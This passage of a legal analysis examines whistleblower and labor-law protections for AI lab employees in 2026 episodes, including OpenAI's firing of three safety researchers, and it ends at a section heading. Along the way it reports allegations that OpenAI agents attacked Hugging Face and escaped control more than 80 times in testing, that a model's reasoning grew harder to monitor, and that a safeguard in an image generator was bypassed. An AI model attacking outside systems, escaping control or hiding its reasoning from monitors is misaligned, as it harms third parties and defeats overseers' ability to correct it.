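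On November 15, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading and endangering the public, a case about the kind of danger that SB 53 addresses (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days in July. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

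Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and nuisance laws. The complaint quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control," but the quote doesn't show that any of them used SB 53's channels. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators details of the incidents, which an employee might be able to supply.

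Her protection would depend on the incident. Under SB 53, a developer must report losing control of a model only if someone dies or is injured, or if the event fits another category, such as deception that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to report many of the 80 losses of control. To be protected, an employee who told the Attorney General about one of them would need reasonable cause to believe that it revealed a catastrophic risk or some other violation of law.

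## What must a dismissed employee prove, and what can they win?

An employer that fires someone over a disclosure often gives another reason, such as poor performance, a reorganization or a breach of confidentiality. Lawyers call this a pretext if it hides the real, unlawful reason. The employee rarely has direct evidence of what her managers were thinking, so her chances depend heavily on who has to prove what.

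### Proving the real reason

The Board's test comes from *Wright Line* (1980). A Massachusetts manufacturer fired Bernard Lamoureux, an inspector and leading union supporter, after managers found discrepancies in his time records. The Board ruled for him, partly because the company had been more lenient with other employees.

Under *Wright Line*, the General Counsel must show that protected activity was a motivating factor in the dismissal, usually by proving that the employee engaged in the activity and that the employer knew about it and was hostile to it. The employer can still win by showing that it would probably have fired the employee anyway. In 2025, an appeals court sent the case of Ronald Vincer, who had complained about COVID precautions, back to the Board on the question of whether his employer would have fired him anyway.

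The *Wright Line* test matters only if the employer's motive is in dispute. If the lab in Version B admits it fired the five colleagues for their joint statement, the case depends on whether the Act protected the statement. If the lab says it fired them for missing deadlines, the test applies. Evidence in the colleagues' favor would include good performance reviews, a dismissal soon after the statement, and coworkers who missed the same deadlines and kept their jobs.

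California's test is easier for employees. Under Labor Code section 1102.6, an employee only has to show that her protected disclosure was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

The state's supreme court confirmed this in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson sold paint for PPG and said his supervisor had told him to mix slow-selling paint to the wrong color so PPG would not have to buy it back from a store. He reported this to the company's ethics hotline. PPG later fired him, citing poor sales and performance. A federal judge ruled against him because he had not shown that these reasons were a pretext. The state supreme court held that section 1102.6 does not require an employee to show that. An employer can be liable even if its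 stated reason was genuine, as long as the disclosure also contributed to the decision.

Suppose a lab's evidence makes it 60% likely that it would have fired a tester anyway. That would be enough at the Board, where the lab only has to show that this was more likely than not. Section 1102.6 requires clear and convincing evidence, which 60% would not meet, so the tester should win under that section. Since 2024, California has also generally presumed retaliation if an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of certain protected activity, though the employer can rebut the presumption.

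SB 53 has its own burden-shifting rule for covered employees, section 1107.1(g), which closely follows section 1102.6. As the Institute for Law & AI notes, employees who report SB 53 violations under the general whistleblower law can use section 1102.6 itself.

These rules would help the tester in Version C, but she would still have to show that the lab knew or suspected she had contacted the attorney general. That could be difficult if she reported confidentially. Posting the logs as well would hurt her case, because the lab could argue that it would have fired anyone who published internal records. If it had fired others for doing that, it might meet even California's high standard.

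### Deadlines and remedies

A dismissed employee has six months to file a Board charge, usually counted from the day the employer tells her of its decision. Even a government shutdown doesn't extend the deadline, according to the NLRB's *General Counsel Memos* page. If she spends those months negotiating with the lab, she can lose her federal labor claim while her state claims remain open.

| Route | Deadline | Who brings the case | Main remedies |
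|---|---|---|---|
| Board charge under Section 7 | Six months | The General Counsel | Reinstatement; back pay minus what she earned elsewhere |
| California Labor Code § 1102.5 | Three years to sue; one year to complain to the state Labor Commissioner | The employee or the commissioner | Lost pay, damages for emotional distress, attorney's fees, a penalty of up to $10,000 |
| SB 53, Labor Code § 1107.1 | None stated; probably three years | The covered employee | Court orders, attorney's fees and probably damages |
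| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 180 days to complain to the Labor Department | The employee, who can later move the case to federal court | Reinstatement, back pay, other losses, attorney's fees |

The main advantage of a Board charge is that it costs the employee almost nothing, because government lawyers investigate and prosecute the case. But she doesn't control the case, and the General Counsel can settle it over her objection. In a state suit, she chooses her own lawyer and decides whether to settle. The prospect of recovering attorney's fees makes it easier to find a lawyer who will wait to be paid. Employees who sue in California often add a claim for dismissal in violation of public policy, which can lead to punitive damages if the employer acted maliciously.

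The Board cannot award punitive damages or compensate an employee for distress. In *Thryv* (2022), it expanded its remedies to cover other direct or foreseeable financial losses, such as medical bills after an employee loses her insurance. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether it has that power, with the Ninth Circuit accepting the expanded remedies and the Third Circuit rejecting them. Carey wants the Board to abandon these remedies, according to CDF Labor Law's *GC Carey Issues Much-Anticipated NLRB Guidance* (2026). *Thryv* was apparently still in force in early December 2026.

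### Unvested equity

Back pay is a weak remedy for AI researchers because their other earnings are subtracted from it, and they can often find another well-paid job quickly. Their biggest loss may be equity. Suppose an engineer receives shares worth $1.2 million that vest evenly over four years, and the lab fires her after 18 months. She keeps shares worth $450,000 and loses the other $750,000.

A dismissed employee would have trouble claiming her lost unvested shares as unpaid wages. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the California Supreme Court let a company keep the unvested stock of an employee who had resigned. She would instead have to claim the value of the shares as damages for the unlawful dismissal.

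In a Board case, back pay should in principle include shares that would have vested, and reinstatement would let her resume vesting. The parties may disagree about what the shares are worth, especially if nobody can trade them freely. If the lab's value tripled after it fired her, her loss could be $750,000 or $2.25 million, depending on the date the Board used to value the shares. The lab could also ask the Board to subtract equity she received from a new employer. A California jury would face similar valuation problems.

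Delay makes this worse. Vincer's case was still unresolved five years after he lost his job, which is longer than a typical four-year vesting schedule. An employee with stock options may also have only about 90 days after leaving to buy her vested shares, so she may need a lot of cash long before any ruling.

A court order returning her to work early in the case would therefore be especially valuable. Under California's general whistleblower law, she can ask for one herself and needs to show only reasonable cause to believe the employer broke the law. SB 53 also lets covered employees seek early court orders. In a Board case, only the agency can ask for one. The Supreme Court made it harder for the agency to get these orders in *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), which began when Starbucks fired workers in Memphis who had invited a television crew into their store to publicize their union campaign.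 The Court held that judges must apply the usual demanding test for an injunction, which includes whether the agency is likely to win and whether waiting would cause irreparable harm.

A lab that wants to settle could offer to let some of the employee's equity vest, perhaps in exchange for a promise to stay silent. In that case, she would have to choose between the equity and warning the public.

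### Arbitration

An arbitration clause can't block a Board charge, but it is a serious obstacle to a state suit. A valid clause can cover claims under section 1102.5 or SB 53, and in 2023 the Ninth Circuit blocked California's attempt to ban mandatory employment arbitration.

The employee keeps her rights under the whistleblower statute in arbitration. In *Armendariz v. Foundation Health* (2000), the California Supreme Court required a neutral arbitrator, adequate access to evidence and the same remedies a court could award, with the employer paying the costs unique to arbitration. But she loses a jury trial, the chance to put a safety failure on the public record through a court complaint, and usually a public hearing.

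An employee can partly avoid the arbitration clause by filing a complaint with the state Labor Commissioner. In *Crestwood Behavioral Health v. Lacy* (2021), a California appeals court held that an employee's arbitration agreement did not prevent the commissioner from investigating her retaliation complaint. An employee at a listed company can still take a Sarbanes-Oxley claim to court.

### The Board in late 2026

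In August 2026 the Senate confirmed James Macy, a Republican, and gave David Prouty, the Board's only Democrat, a second term (Wiessner, 2026, *US Senate confirms Trump nominees for labor board, cementing Republican control*). The Board then had three Republicans, Macy, Scott Mayer and the chair, James Murphy, and one vacant seat. Murphy and Mayer had told the Senate that they would keep the custom of requiring three votes to overturn a precedent, and the Republicans now have enough votes to do so without Prouty.

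Before Macy arrived, Murphy and Mayer revived a rule that makes it harder to hold a company responsible as a "joint employer" of contract workers. A tester who works at a lab through a staffing firm may therefore have a claim only against the firm, even if the lab wanted her removed.

In January, Carey told her staff that, unlike many of her predecessors, she would not immediately issue a list of precedents to reconsider (NLRB). By August she had named 13. She had already asked the Board to change seven of them and planned to challenge the other six when a suitable case arose, according to Jackson Lewis. Her February memorandum set new limits on remedies and encouraged settlement, according to Conn Maciel Carey's *NLRB’s General Counsel Signals New Priorities*.

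The agency is also short of staff. It received 21,292 unfair labor practice charges in fiscal year 2024, 7% more than the year before, after its workforce and inflation-adjusted budget had shrunk for years. In October 2026 it closed its Memphis office to save money and divided the work between New Orleans and Little Rock (Law360's *NLRB Closes Memphis Subregional Office*). Workers who gave evidence in *National Labor Relations Board v. State of California* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) described charges that had been pending for several years.

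A December 2025 procedure for handling charges has been controversial. Boyle (2026), in *Trump's NLRB Doesn't Want to Investigate Worker Complaints*, argues that Carey is reducing the number of cases by making complaints harder to file. According to Franczek's *No Fireworks Yet*, the agency denied that the procedure placed new burdens on people filing charges or would lead to more dismissals. Either way, an AI employee would be wise to have her evidence and witnesses' names ready.

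### Is the Board's structure constitutional?

The National Labor Relations Act lets the president remove Board members only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. SpaceX and other employers argue that this protection unconstitutionally limits the president's power. They also object to the job protection for the agency's administrative law judges.

In 2025 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld orders that stopped the agency from proceeding against SpaceX and two other employers. It reasoned that merely having to appear before an unconstitutionally structured agency causes irreparable harm. The Third Circuit disagreed later that year and held that a trial court had no authority to issue such an order. SpaceX's later appeal was dismissed in June 2026, but that does not appear to have affected the 2025 precedent. A San Francisco lab that fires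 someone in California would probably have to bring such a suit there, where the Fifth Circuit's ruling isn't binding.

President Trump has also challenged the same protection by firing Gwynne Wilcox, a Democratic member. The Economic Policy Institute reports that he accused her of decisions that "unduly disfavored" employers. A federal appeals court upheld her removal in December 2025. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the firing of a member of the Federal Trade Commission who had nearly identical protection. Wiessner reported that Wilcox's own petition was still pending as of August.

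If Wilcox loses, the Board can keep deciding cases, but its members will know that a president may fire them over their decisions. Employers would also lose part of their argument for stopping cases, because members would no longer have the protection from removal employers object to. The dispute over the administrative law judges would remain.

### California's and New York's substitutes

Under *San Diego Building Trades Council v. Garmon* (1959), states may not regulate conduct that the NLRA even arguably protects or prohibits, however slow the Board is. If the Version B colleagues file a charge and the General Counsel rejects it, they generally can't bring the same Section 7 claim in a California court. They would need a separate state right, such as the right to disclose working conditions, and the lab might argue that *Garmon* blocks a claim under that right too.

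California tried to create an alternative with AB 288, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. The law lets private-sector workers take labor cases to the state's Public Employment Relations Board, which normally handles government workers' cases, if the NLRB can't or doesn't act. The NLRB sued, and on December 26, 2025, a federal judge blocked most of the law.

The judge blocked the parts that would have applied when the Board lacked a quorum, lost its independence or took too long. The judge acknowledged that delay harms workers, but found that Congress set no deadlines and expected the Board to have vacancies at times.

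The judge allowed California to use the law in three situations: when workers lose coverage under the NLRA, when the NLRB expressly gives up jurisdiction, and when a court stops the NLRB from processing a case because of a constitutional challenge. A lab that won an order like SpaceX's could therefore face the same complaint before a state agency. Littler's *Federal Court Mostly Blocks California’s Push* called this remaining authority "(for now) academic."

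This could become important for xAI if the Railway Labor Act turns out to cover its California staff. Those employees might argue that they had lost NLRA coverage or that the NLRB had given up jurisdiction. xAI could reply that the NLRA had always excluded such workers and that the Railway Labor Act also overrides state law. No court is known to have decided this.

New York's law went further, letting a state agency hear private-sector cases unless the NLRB had "successfully asserted" jurisdiction over the employer. Amazon challenged the law, and a federal judge permanently blocked it on July 20, 2026. The judge said that complaints about the NLRB's effectiveness were for Congress to address (Eron and Gruttadaurio, 2026, *Federal Court Permanently Enjoins New York State’s Effort to Replace the NLRB*). The next month, the NLRB asked the California court to block AB 288 permanently, citing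 recent decisions in other cases (Law360, *NLRB Seeks To Permanently Block Calif. Fill-In Law*). No ruling on that request had come to light by early December.

### How unions and employers see the change

The Economic Policy Institute, which supports unions, says that the Board has begun to roll back workers' protections, and wants the next Congress to make labor law reform a priority. Some workers now avoid the Board. OnLabor reports that Stanford's residential assistants won a favorable ruling in September, but on October 5 withdrew their request for a union election because they feared that the Board would use their case to overturn student workers' rights nationwide.

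Lawyers for employers see Carey's approach as a correction. Employment Law Worldview's *Turning the Page* accuses her predecessor, Jennifer Abruzzo, of working with a Democratic majority to tilt the law heavily toward unions. Carey presents her program as a return to basics and says she has reduced a historic backlog so that parties get prompt decisions (NLRB). She also argues that separate state systems would give workers less protection and make the law less consistent (NLRB).

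Faster decisions would help a dismissed engineer whose equity is at stake, provided the agency doesn't speed up by discouraging good charges or accepting low settlements. The five colleagues in Version B would be asking the Board to treat time for AI safety testing as a working condition. A loss could set a precedent against testers at every other lab, so they might reasonably prefer to settle.

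## How does the law apply to disclosures AI employees have made?

AI employees have publicly criticized their companies' safety practices several times since 2024. No court or labor agency is known to have ruled on any of the four episodes below, so the legal conclusions about them are analysis, and some rest on disputed facts.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company let two safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack. Korbak was METR's technical point of contact, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

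The inquiry into the three researchers seems to have begun with OpenAI suspecting a leak to The Information, which published an article on September 1 about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings that month, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by *The Wall Street Journal*. The company reportedly found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026).

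OpenAI says it fired the employees for mishandling sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of violations, and that it did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026) quotes an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." By October 9, the company had not said publicly what information any of them had mishandled.

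The researchers say the company gave each of them a different reason:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He got no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to mean that the company thought he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies.
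- Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. It had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she reported it to the executive within minutes.

On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They deny that they were the source for The Information's article, which they say undermined their work. They say Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them and kept his managers informed. They also argue that the firings have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that it agreed with the letter's recommendations but stood by the dismissals.

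On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman. They asked him to explain by November 13 what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. Individual members of Congress can't compel a company to reply, but OpenAI's answers could matter in a lawsuit if they differed from what it had told the researchers. No lawsuit or Board charge by the three had come to light by the end of October. They have until about April 1, 2027, to file a charge. The California Attorney General's November suit against OpenAI relies on unfair competition and nuisance law, not on any ban on retaliation.

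### Could the three challenge their dismissals?

OpenAI can't have fired the researchers for their public letter, because they published it a week after the dismissals. Any claim over the dismissals has to rest on what they did before October 1, which includes their contact with outsiders and their advocacy inside the company.

SB 53 is the obvious law to try. OpenAI is a large frontier developer, and people who investigate an AI attack on another company are probably covered employees. Wang probably qualifies too, since she helped lead the company's work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). But METR, Redwood and Greenblatt are not permitted recipients. Korbak could argue that telling METR was like reporting internally, since METR was working for OpenAI. METR's staff were neither his managers nor his fellow employees, however, so they don't fit the statute's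 list of internal recipients.

The researchers' internal advocacy is more likely to be protected. According to Free Press Journal, they had campaigned inside the company to keep the workings of its AI systems visible to people. Balesni says he discussed the subject with board members and top executives, who presumably had authority over him. If he warned them that a model with less visible workings posed a catastrophic risk, SB 53 probably protected the warning.

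Korbak and colleagues mostly propose policies, such as commitments by several companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. Recommending a policy may not count as disclosing that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger. Balesni would have a stronger case for protection if he had sent a message saying that a particular model might evade control and explaining how that could cause mass harm. Section 1102.5 would instead protect him only if he had reported a suspected violation of law, such as a breach of OpenAI's published safety framework.

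The House Democrats describe a warning that would fit these statutes better. According to Constantin, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, and the executives said that testing had to be quick to keep releases on schedule. If OpenAI punished either employee for this warning, that employee would probably have a stronger claim than one based on the Signal chats, because the warning was specific and went to people with authority.

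If one of the three can prove they made a protected report, California's rules on proof would help, because they favor employees. Korbak says he was told in person that the reason was his communication with METR, and he could point out that this does not match what OpenAI told Fortune. Employees often use a change of explanation as evidence of pretext.

OpenAI also has evidence on its side. It seems to have started its inquiry because of a news article, not a safety complaint. Disappearing messages also look suspicious in a leak investigation, although many people use them for ordinary privacy. And the company had fired someone on similar grounds before, dismissing the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He disputed this, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. OpenAI could present his dismissal as proof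 that it enforces its rules consistently, while the three employees could call it part of a pattern of using those rules against safety staff.

Wang's claim is harder to assess because the reason she says she was given does not involve outside organizations. She would first have to identify a protected disclosure of her own, and then her best evidence might be a colleague who kept their job after opening the wrong email.

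A Section 7 claim would have problems with coverage and purpose. Korbak co-wrote OpenAI's safety strategy, and Balesni was working out commitments with executives, so the company could argue that they were managerial employees, but it would have to show that they had real discretion over policy and were not just giving expert advice. The internal campaign was probably concerted activity if they pursued it together. Korbak's routine exchanges with METR probably weren't, since he was carrying out an assignment.

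The campaign's purpose is the weakest part of this claim. Keeping a model's reasoning visible concerns the product, and the Board denied protection even to nursing home staff who were worried about patients. The researchers could reply that they needed to read the models' reasoning to do their jobs, much as a nurse needs enough colleagues on a shift. That's reasonable, but they seem to have cared mainly about preventing a disaster, and a Board that reads "mutual aid or protection" narrowly would probably find that this was their purpose.

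If they overcame that problem, *NLRB v. Burnup & Sims* (1964) could help them. In that case, an employer fired two union organizers because it honestly but wrongly believed that they had threatened to dynamite its property. The Supreme Court held that firing someone for misconduct during protected activity violates the Act if the misconduct never happened, even if the employer acted in good faith. So if the Signal chats were protected and the researchers leaked nothing in them, OpenAI's honest suspicion would be no defense. But once an employer shows that its belief was honest, the General Counsel has to prove that the misconduct didn't occur, which would be hard to do with messages that have disappeared.

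Whether OpenAI could legally ask to see the chats is a separate question. Section 980 of California's Labor Code generally forbids employers to ask for access to employees' personal online accounts and messages. However, an employer may ask for messages it reasonably believes are relevant to an investigation of misconduct, as long as it uses them only for that investigation or a related proceeding. This exception probably covers a suspected leak of model designs. Questioning employees about protected activity can also violate the NLRA, but that again depends on whether the chats were protected.

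The researchers might also rely on OpenAI's promise not to retaliate over safety concerns raised in good faith. The promise applies even if no law was broken. But it might not cover private chats with a researcher at another organization, and the same policy treats leaks of confidential information as misconduct.

On the public evidence, the researchers' best chance is a claim under California law based on something they told OpenAI's managers, but nobody has yet published an internal report of theirs that clearly qualifies for protection. If they made no such report, OpenAI may have been free to fire them even if they had leaked nothing, because an at-will employer doesn't need a fair or accurate reason.

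### The letter they published afterward

The October 8 letter has a better claim to Section 7 protection than most earlier disclosures. The NLRA can cover former employees, and the three who wrote this letter acted together. They protested sudden dismissals and asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organizations, so that "no one has to guess" where the limits are. Rules that can get people fired are working conditions. The letter's other two recommendations, on embedding outside auditors and keeping models' reasoning visible, are mostly about the product.

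OpenAI would struggle to call the letter disloyal after announcing that it agreed with the recommendations. The letter also praised the company's earlier culture and its work with auditors.

They did mention that Korbak had investigated why the reasoning of "Astra-class models" had become harder to monitor, a fact that a lab would normally keep to itself. But The Information had already reported on the subject, and the letter quotes a public statement by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki that the ability to monitor models was "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction." So a claim that the fact about Korbak's work was confidential would be weak.

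The letter can't get the three their jobs back, but Section 7 could protect employees still at OpenAI. Those who discuss the firings with each other, or circulate the letter and ask for clearer rules, are acting together over discipline, which is much closer to the core of Section 7 than a debate about model design. If OpenAI punished them for it, they would have a stronger case than the three have over their dismissals. Korbak and colleagues asked the company to share the letter widely with its staff.

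### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. They called for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up, an idea known as "pacing." Wang had coined the term, and 394 of the signers worked at OpenAI, according to Korbak and colleagues.

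NPR reported that some executives of top AI companies had also called for slowing down, but Altman has argued that AI's benefits justify accepting some risks. No company is known to have fired anyone for signing.

Suppose one did. The signers plainly acted together, and it would not matter that they worked for competing companies, because the NLRA's definition of "employee" isn't limited to one employer's employees. Some signers may be supervisors or managers, whom a company could generally fire for signing. The rest would have to show that the letter was for mutual aid or protection.

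The employees' best argument is that the pace of development sets the pace of their work. A lab racing its rivals sets shorter deadlines, which leave its testers less time to do their jobs properly. They could add that *Eastex*, the minimum-wage case, lets employees seek help beyond their own employer, and that doing so makes sense when no lab will slow down alone.

The companies would answer that the signers were trying to protect humanity, not themselves as employees. They would add that a slowdown might hurt the signers as employees, since much of their pay is equity in companies whose value depends on rapid progress. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because employees are free to prefer shorter hours to more money, and the Board doesn't consider whether a demand would make them richer.

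The first point is much stronger. Ronald Meisburg, the Board member who called patients' well-being a nursing home's "product," later advised the agency's regional offices as its General Counsel. His 2008 memorandum on employees' political advocacy, written after many workers had left work to attend immigration rallies, requires a direct connection between the specific issue and the employees' concerns about their work. The memorandum is guidance and not a ruling, but it is a sensible application of *Eastex*. A call to raise the minimum wage easily meets this test, but a call to slow down AI because it might escape human control probably doesn't, unless the signers link it to their own working conditions.

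Section 7 probably does not protect most people who signed the letter for the reason it is known for. They could improve their position with a second letter asking for minimum testing periods and enough staff to do the testing. A group of employees who had already complained to their managers about rushed tests could also argue that signing the letter continued that complaint.

The disloyalty doctrine is less of a threat to the signers. They criticized how fast the whole industry is moving, including their employers' rivals, and did not tell customers to avoid a particular product. A company whose executives favor slowing down would struggle to argue that the same opinion is disloyal. However, the television technicians in *Jefferson Standard* lost partly because they never mentioned a labor dispute, and the signers might have the same problem.

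Whistleblower laws would not help the signers, because they addressed the public and were mainly expressing an opinion. In California, they might do better with sections 1101 and 1102 of the Labor Code, older provisions that forbid employers to control employees' political activities or to influence them by threatening dismissal. In *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone* (1979), the California Supreme Court interpreted "political activity" to include supporting a cause, not only a candidate or party. A public campaign to slow down AI seems to qualify.

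A fired signer would still have to show that the company fired them for the political activity itself, usually as part of a rule or policy, and not for something like a breach of confidentiality. These sections also wouldn't excuse publishing internal records. New York's protection for political activity is narrower and mostly covers running for office, campaigning and fundraising.

The letter could also become evidence in the dispute over the OpenAI dismissals. Wang might argue that the company wanted to remove the person who gave the campaign its central idea. OpenAI could reply that hundreds of its employees signed it and that the company is not known to have fired the rest. That reply would be less convincing if Wang could show that executives were hostile to the letter and saw her as a leader.

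### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced in September 2026 that he was leaving the AI industry. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead without acting responsibly, according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), and his statements spread quickly on X. Lawmakers from both parties responded by calling for new rules. He and representatives of both companies later agreed to testify to the New York City Council on October 5, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

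Someone who resigns gives up most of the claims that protect employees. Coxon can't challenge a dismissal or recover lost wages unless he can show that Anthropic effectively forced him out, which would be very difficult in California. In *Turner v. Anheuser-Busch* (1994), the state's supreme court held that an employee must show working conditions so intolerable that a reasonable person would have to resign. It added that a company's wrongdoing doesn't usually make conditions intolerable by itself, so a researcher who leaves because she can't accept her lab's decisions has normally resigned voluntarily.

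Once he has left, Anthropic can't fire him, but four other risks remain:

- **Confidentiality.** His agreement almost certainly still applies. An opinion that companies are moving too fast reveals nothing secret, but an account of an unpublished test result might.
- **Non-disparagement.** Anthropic has promised not to use terms that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. This makes a suit over his criticism unlikely, and he would have a good defense to one.
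- **Defamation.** He said that the companies were "gambling with our lives." A court would probably treat this as opinion. Anthropic would also have trouble calling the underlying fear false, because its own filing for a stock market listing warned of "existential risks to humanity," according to a headline in The Straits Times. A specific claim, such as that a named executive had hidden a failed test, would be much riskier.
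- **Money and work.** He would normally lose his unvested shares. Companies may also be reluctant to hire him, and a truthful but unfavorable reference is generally legal. California does forbid a former employer to use misrepresentations to stop someone from getting a job.

Testifying carries different legal risks from posting. Witnesses before a legislative body generally have strong protection against defamation suits. New York's whistleblower statute counts elected local governments as public bodies and protects former employees, including against acts that would harm their future employment. Coxon's testimony might therefore qualify for protection, but he would have to show that New York law applies to his relationship with a San Francisco-based company and that he described a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger.

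A former employee who worries about a confidentiality agreement should consider asking for a subpoena, because courts are much less willing to punish someone for truthful testimony that a public body compelled than for volunteering the same information. The Council invited Coxon, but it subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit when the company failed to respond. A subpoenaed witness should still ask whether the hearing can take trade secrets in private.

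Resigning may also weaken a person's position under SB 53. The statute protects "covered employees," and it is unclear whether that includes someone who has already left. A safety researcher who plans to quit and to contact the California Attorney General would therefore be safer contacting the Attorney General first. The federal immunity for revealing trade secrets confidentially to an official applies even after a person has left the job.

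Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, took a greater legal risk than Coxon in one respect, because he still worked at Anthropic and had a job to lose. He wrote on X that Coxon was "correct" and that "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," Reuters reported. If Anthropic had fired him, Section 7 would probably not have protected him, because he described a danger to everyone rather than to Anthropic's staff as employees. He could have tried to invoke California's law on political activity. Anthropic's promise about non-disparagement terms limits what it puts in contracts but doesn't expressly rule out dismissal. The company is not known to have punished him.

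### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones, an engineering lead at Microsoft in Washington State, is the closest match to a tester who publicizes a specific failure. In late 2023 he found what he believed was a way around the safeguards in DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator that Microsoft used in its products. He told Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI. That December, he published a letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. He later said he had deleted the post after Microsoft's legal department told him to.

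In January 2024, Jones wrote to Washington's attorney general and to members of Congress. In March he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices. He made both letters public. By then he was focusing on Copilot Designer, Microsoft's public image generator. He said the prompt "car accident" could produce a sexualized picture of a woman, and he showed CNBC other violent and sexual images from the tool. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw it until it had better safeguards, or at least to stop listing it as suitable for everyone in Google's app store.

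Microsoft and OpenAI said the technique Jones reported in December did not bypass their safety systems. Microsoft also said it had internal channels for such concerns and was committed to addressing them. Days after CNBC's report, Microsoft blocked some of the prompts he had complained about. It is not known to have fired him, so his legal protection was never tested.

In March, Jones publicized the failure in the way that carries the least risk of a lawsuit. He used a product that anyone could open and published the images it produced, which Microsoft could hardly claim were trade secrets. The December discovery was riskier to publicize, because a post teaching people to defeat a safeguard could help them do harm, and Microsoft might have argued that he learned of the method through his work.

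Section 7 would probably not have stopped Microsoft from firing him. He spoke for himself and was worried about children and other users, not about his colleagues' working conditions. As an engineering lead, he might also have been a supervisor. For the same reasons, Microsoft's demand that he delete the LinkedIn post was probably lawful under the NLRA. The Board accepted a similar request in *Chipotle*, even though those tweets were about pay, a much more typical subject for Section 7.

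Washington's rule against dismissals that violate public policy would have given Jones a better claim. He could have argued that the company violated consumer protection law by deceptively offering the tool as suitable for everyone, despite what he had shown it. In *Dicomes v. State* (1989), the state's supreme court said judges should weigh the seriousness of the employer's wrongdoing together with how reasonably the employee reported it. Jones went to his employer first, then to the company that made the model, and wrote to regulators before he gave CNBC the images. A judge would probably view that sequence more favorably than a public post made without warning.

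Microsoft would have replied that he was simply unhappy with its product decisions. An image generator can produce offensive pictures without breaking any law, and too lenient an age rating may not be serious enough for a court to step in.

Sarbanes-Oxley would have been less useful because Jones was not alleging that Microsoft had deceived its shareholders, even though the company is publicly traded and the law permits disclosures to both Congress and the FTC.

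If he had worked in California, Section 1102.5 would probably have protected the letter he sent to the FTC, provided he had reasonable cause to suspect a deceptive practice, but almost certainly not the copy he posted on LinkedIn. Microsoft could then have said it was firing him only for the post, and he would have had to show that the letter to the FTC contributed to the decision. SB 53 would not have changed this, since offensive images are far from a catastrophic risk.

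### The episodes compared

| Episode | Recipient | Possible protection | Weakest element |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI researchers, before their dismissal | METR and a Redwood researcher; OpenAI's managers and board members | SB 53 or Labor Code § 1102.5, for internal reports only | No known report of a catastrophic risk or a violation of law |
| OpenAI researchers' letter of October 8 | OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, then the public | Section 7 | Much of the letter is about model safety and not working conditions |
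| *Pacing the Frontier* | The public | Section 7; California's law on political activity | Mutual aid or protection |
| Coxon's resignation | The public, then New York City Council | Anthropic's promise on non-disparagement; perhaps New York's whistleblower statute, for testimony | No dismissal to challenge, and his confidentiality agreement probably still applies |
| Jones's warnings | Microsoft, OpenAI, a state attorney general, Congress, the FTC, the press and the public | Washington's rule against dismissals that violate public policy | Showing that the product violated a clear public policy |

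## Which reforms would protect public disclosure, and what are the objections?

Most American proposals would protect an AI employee who warns an official or a manager, but not one who warns the public. Proposals to protect public warnings come mainly from current and former lab employees and whistleblower support groups. The European Union and the United Kingdom already have laws that protect some public warnings.

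### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

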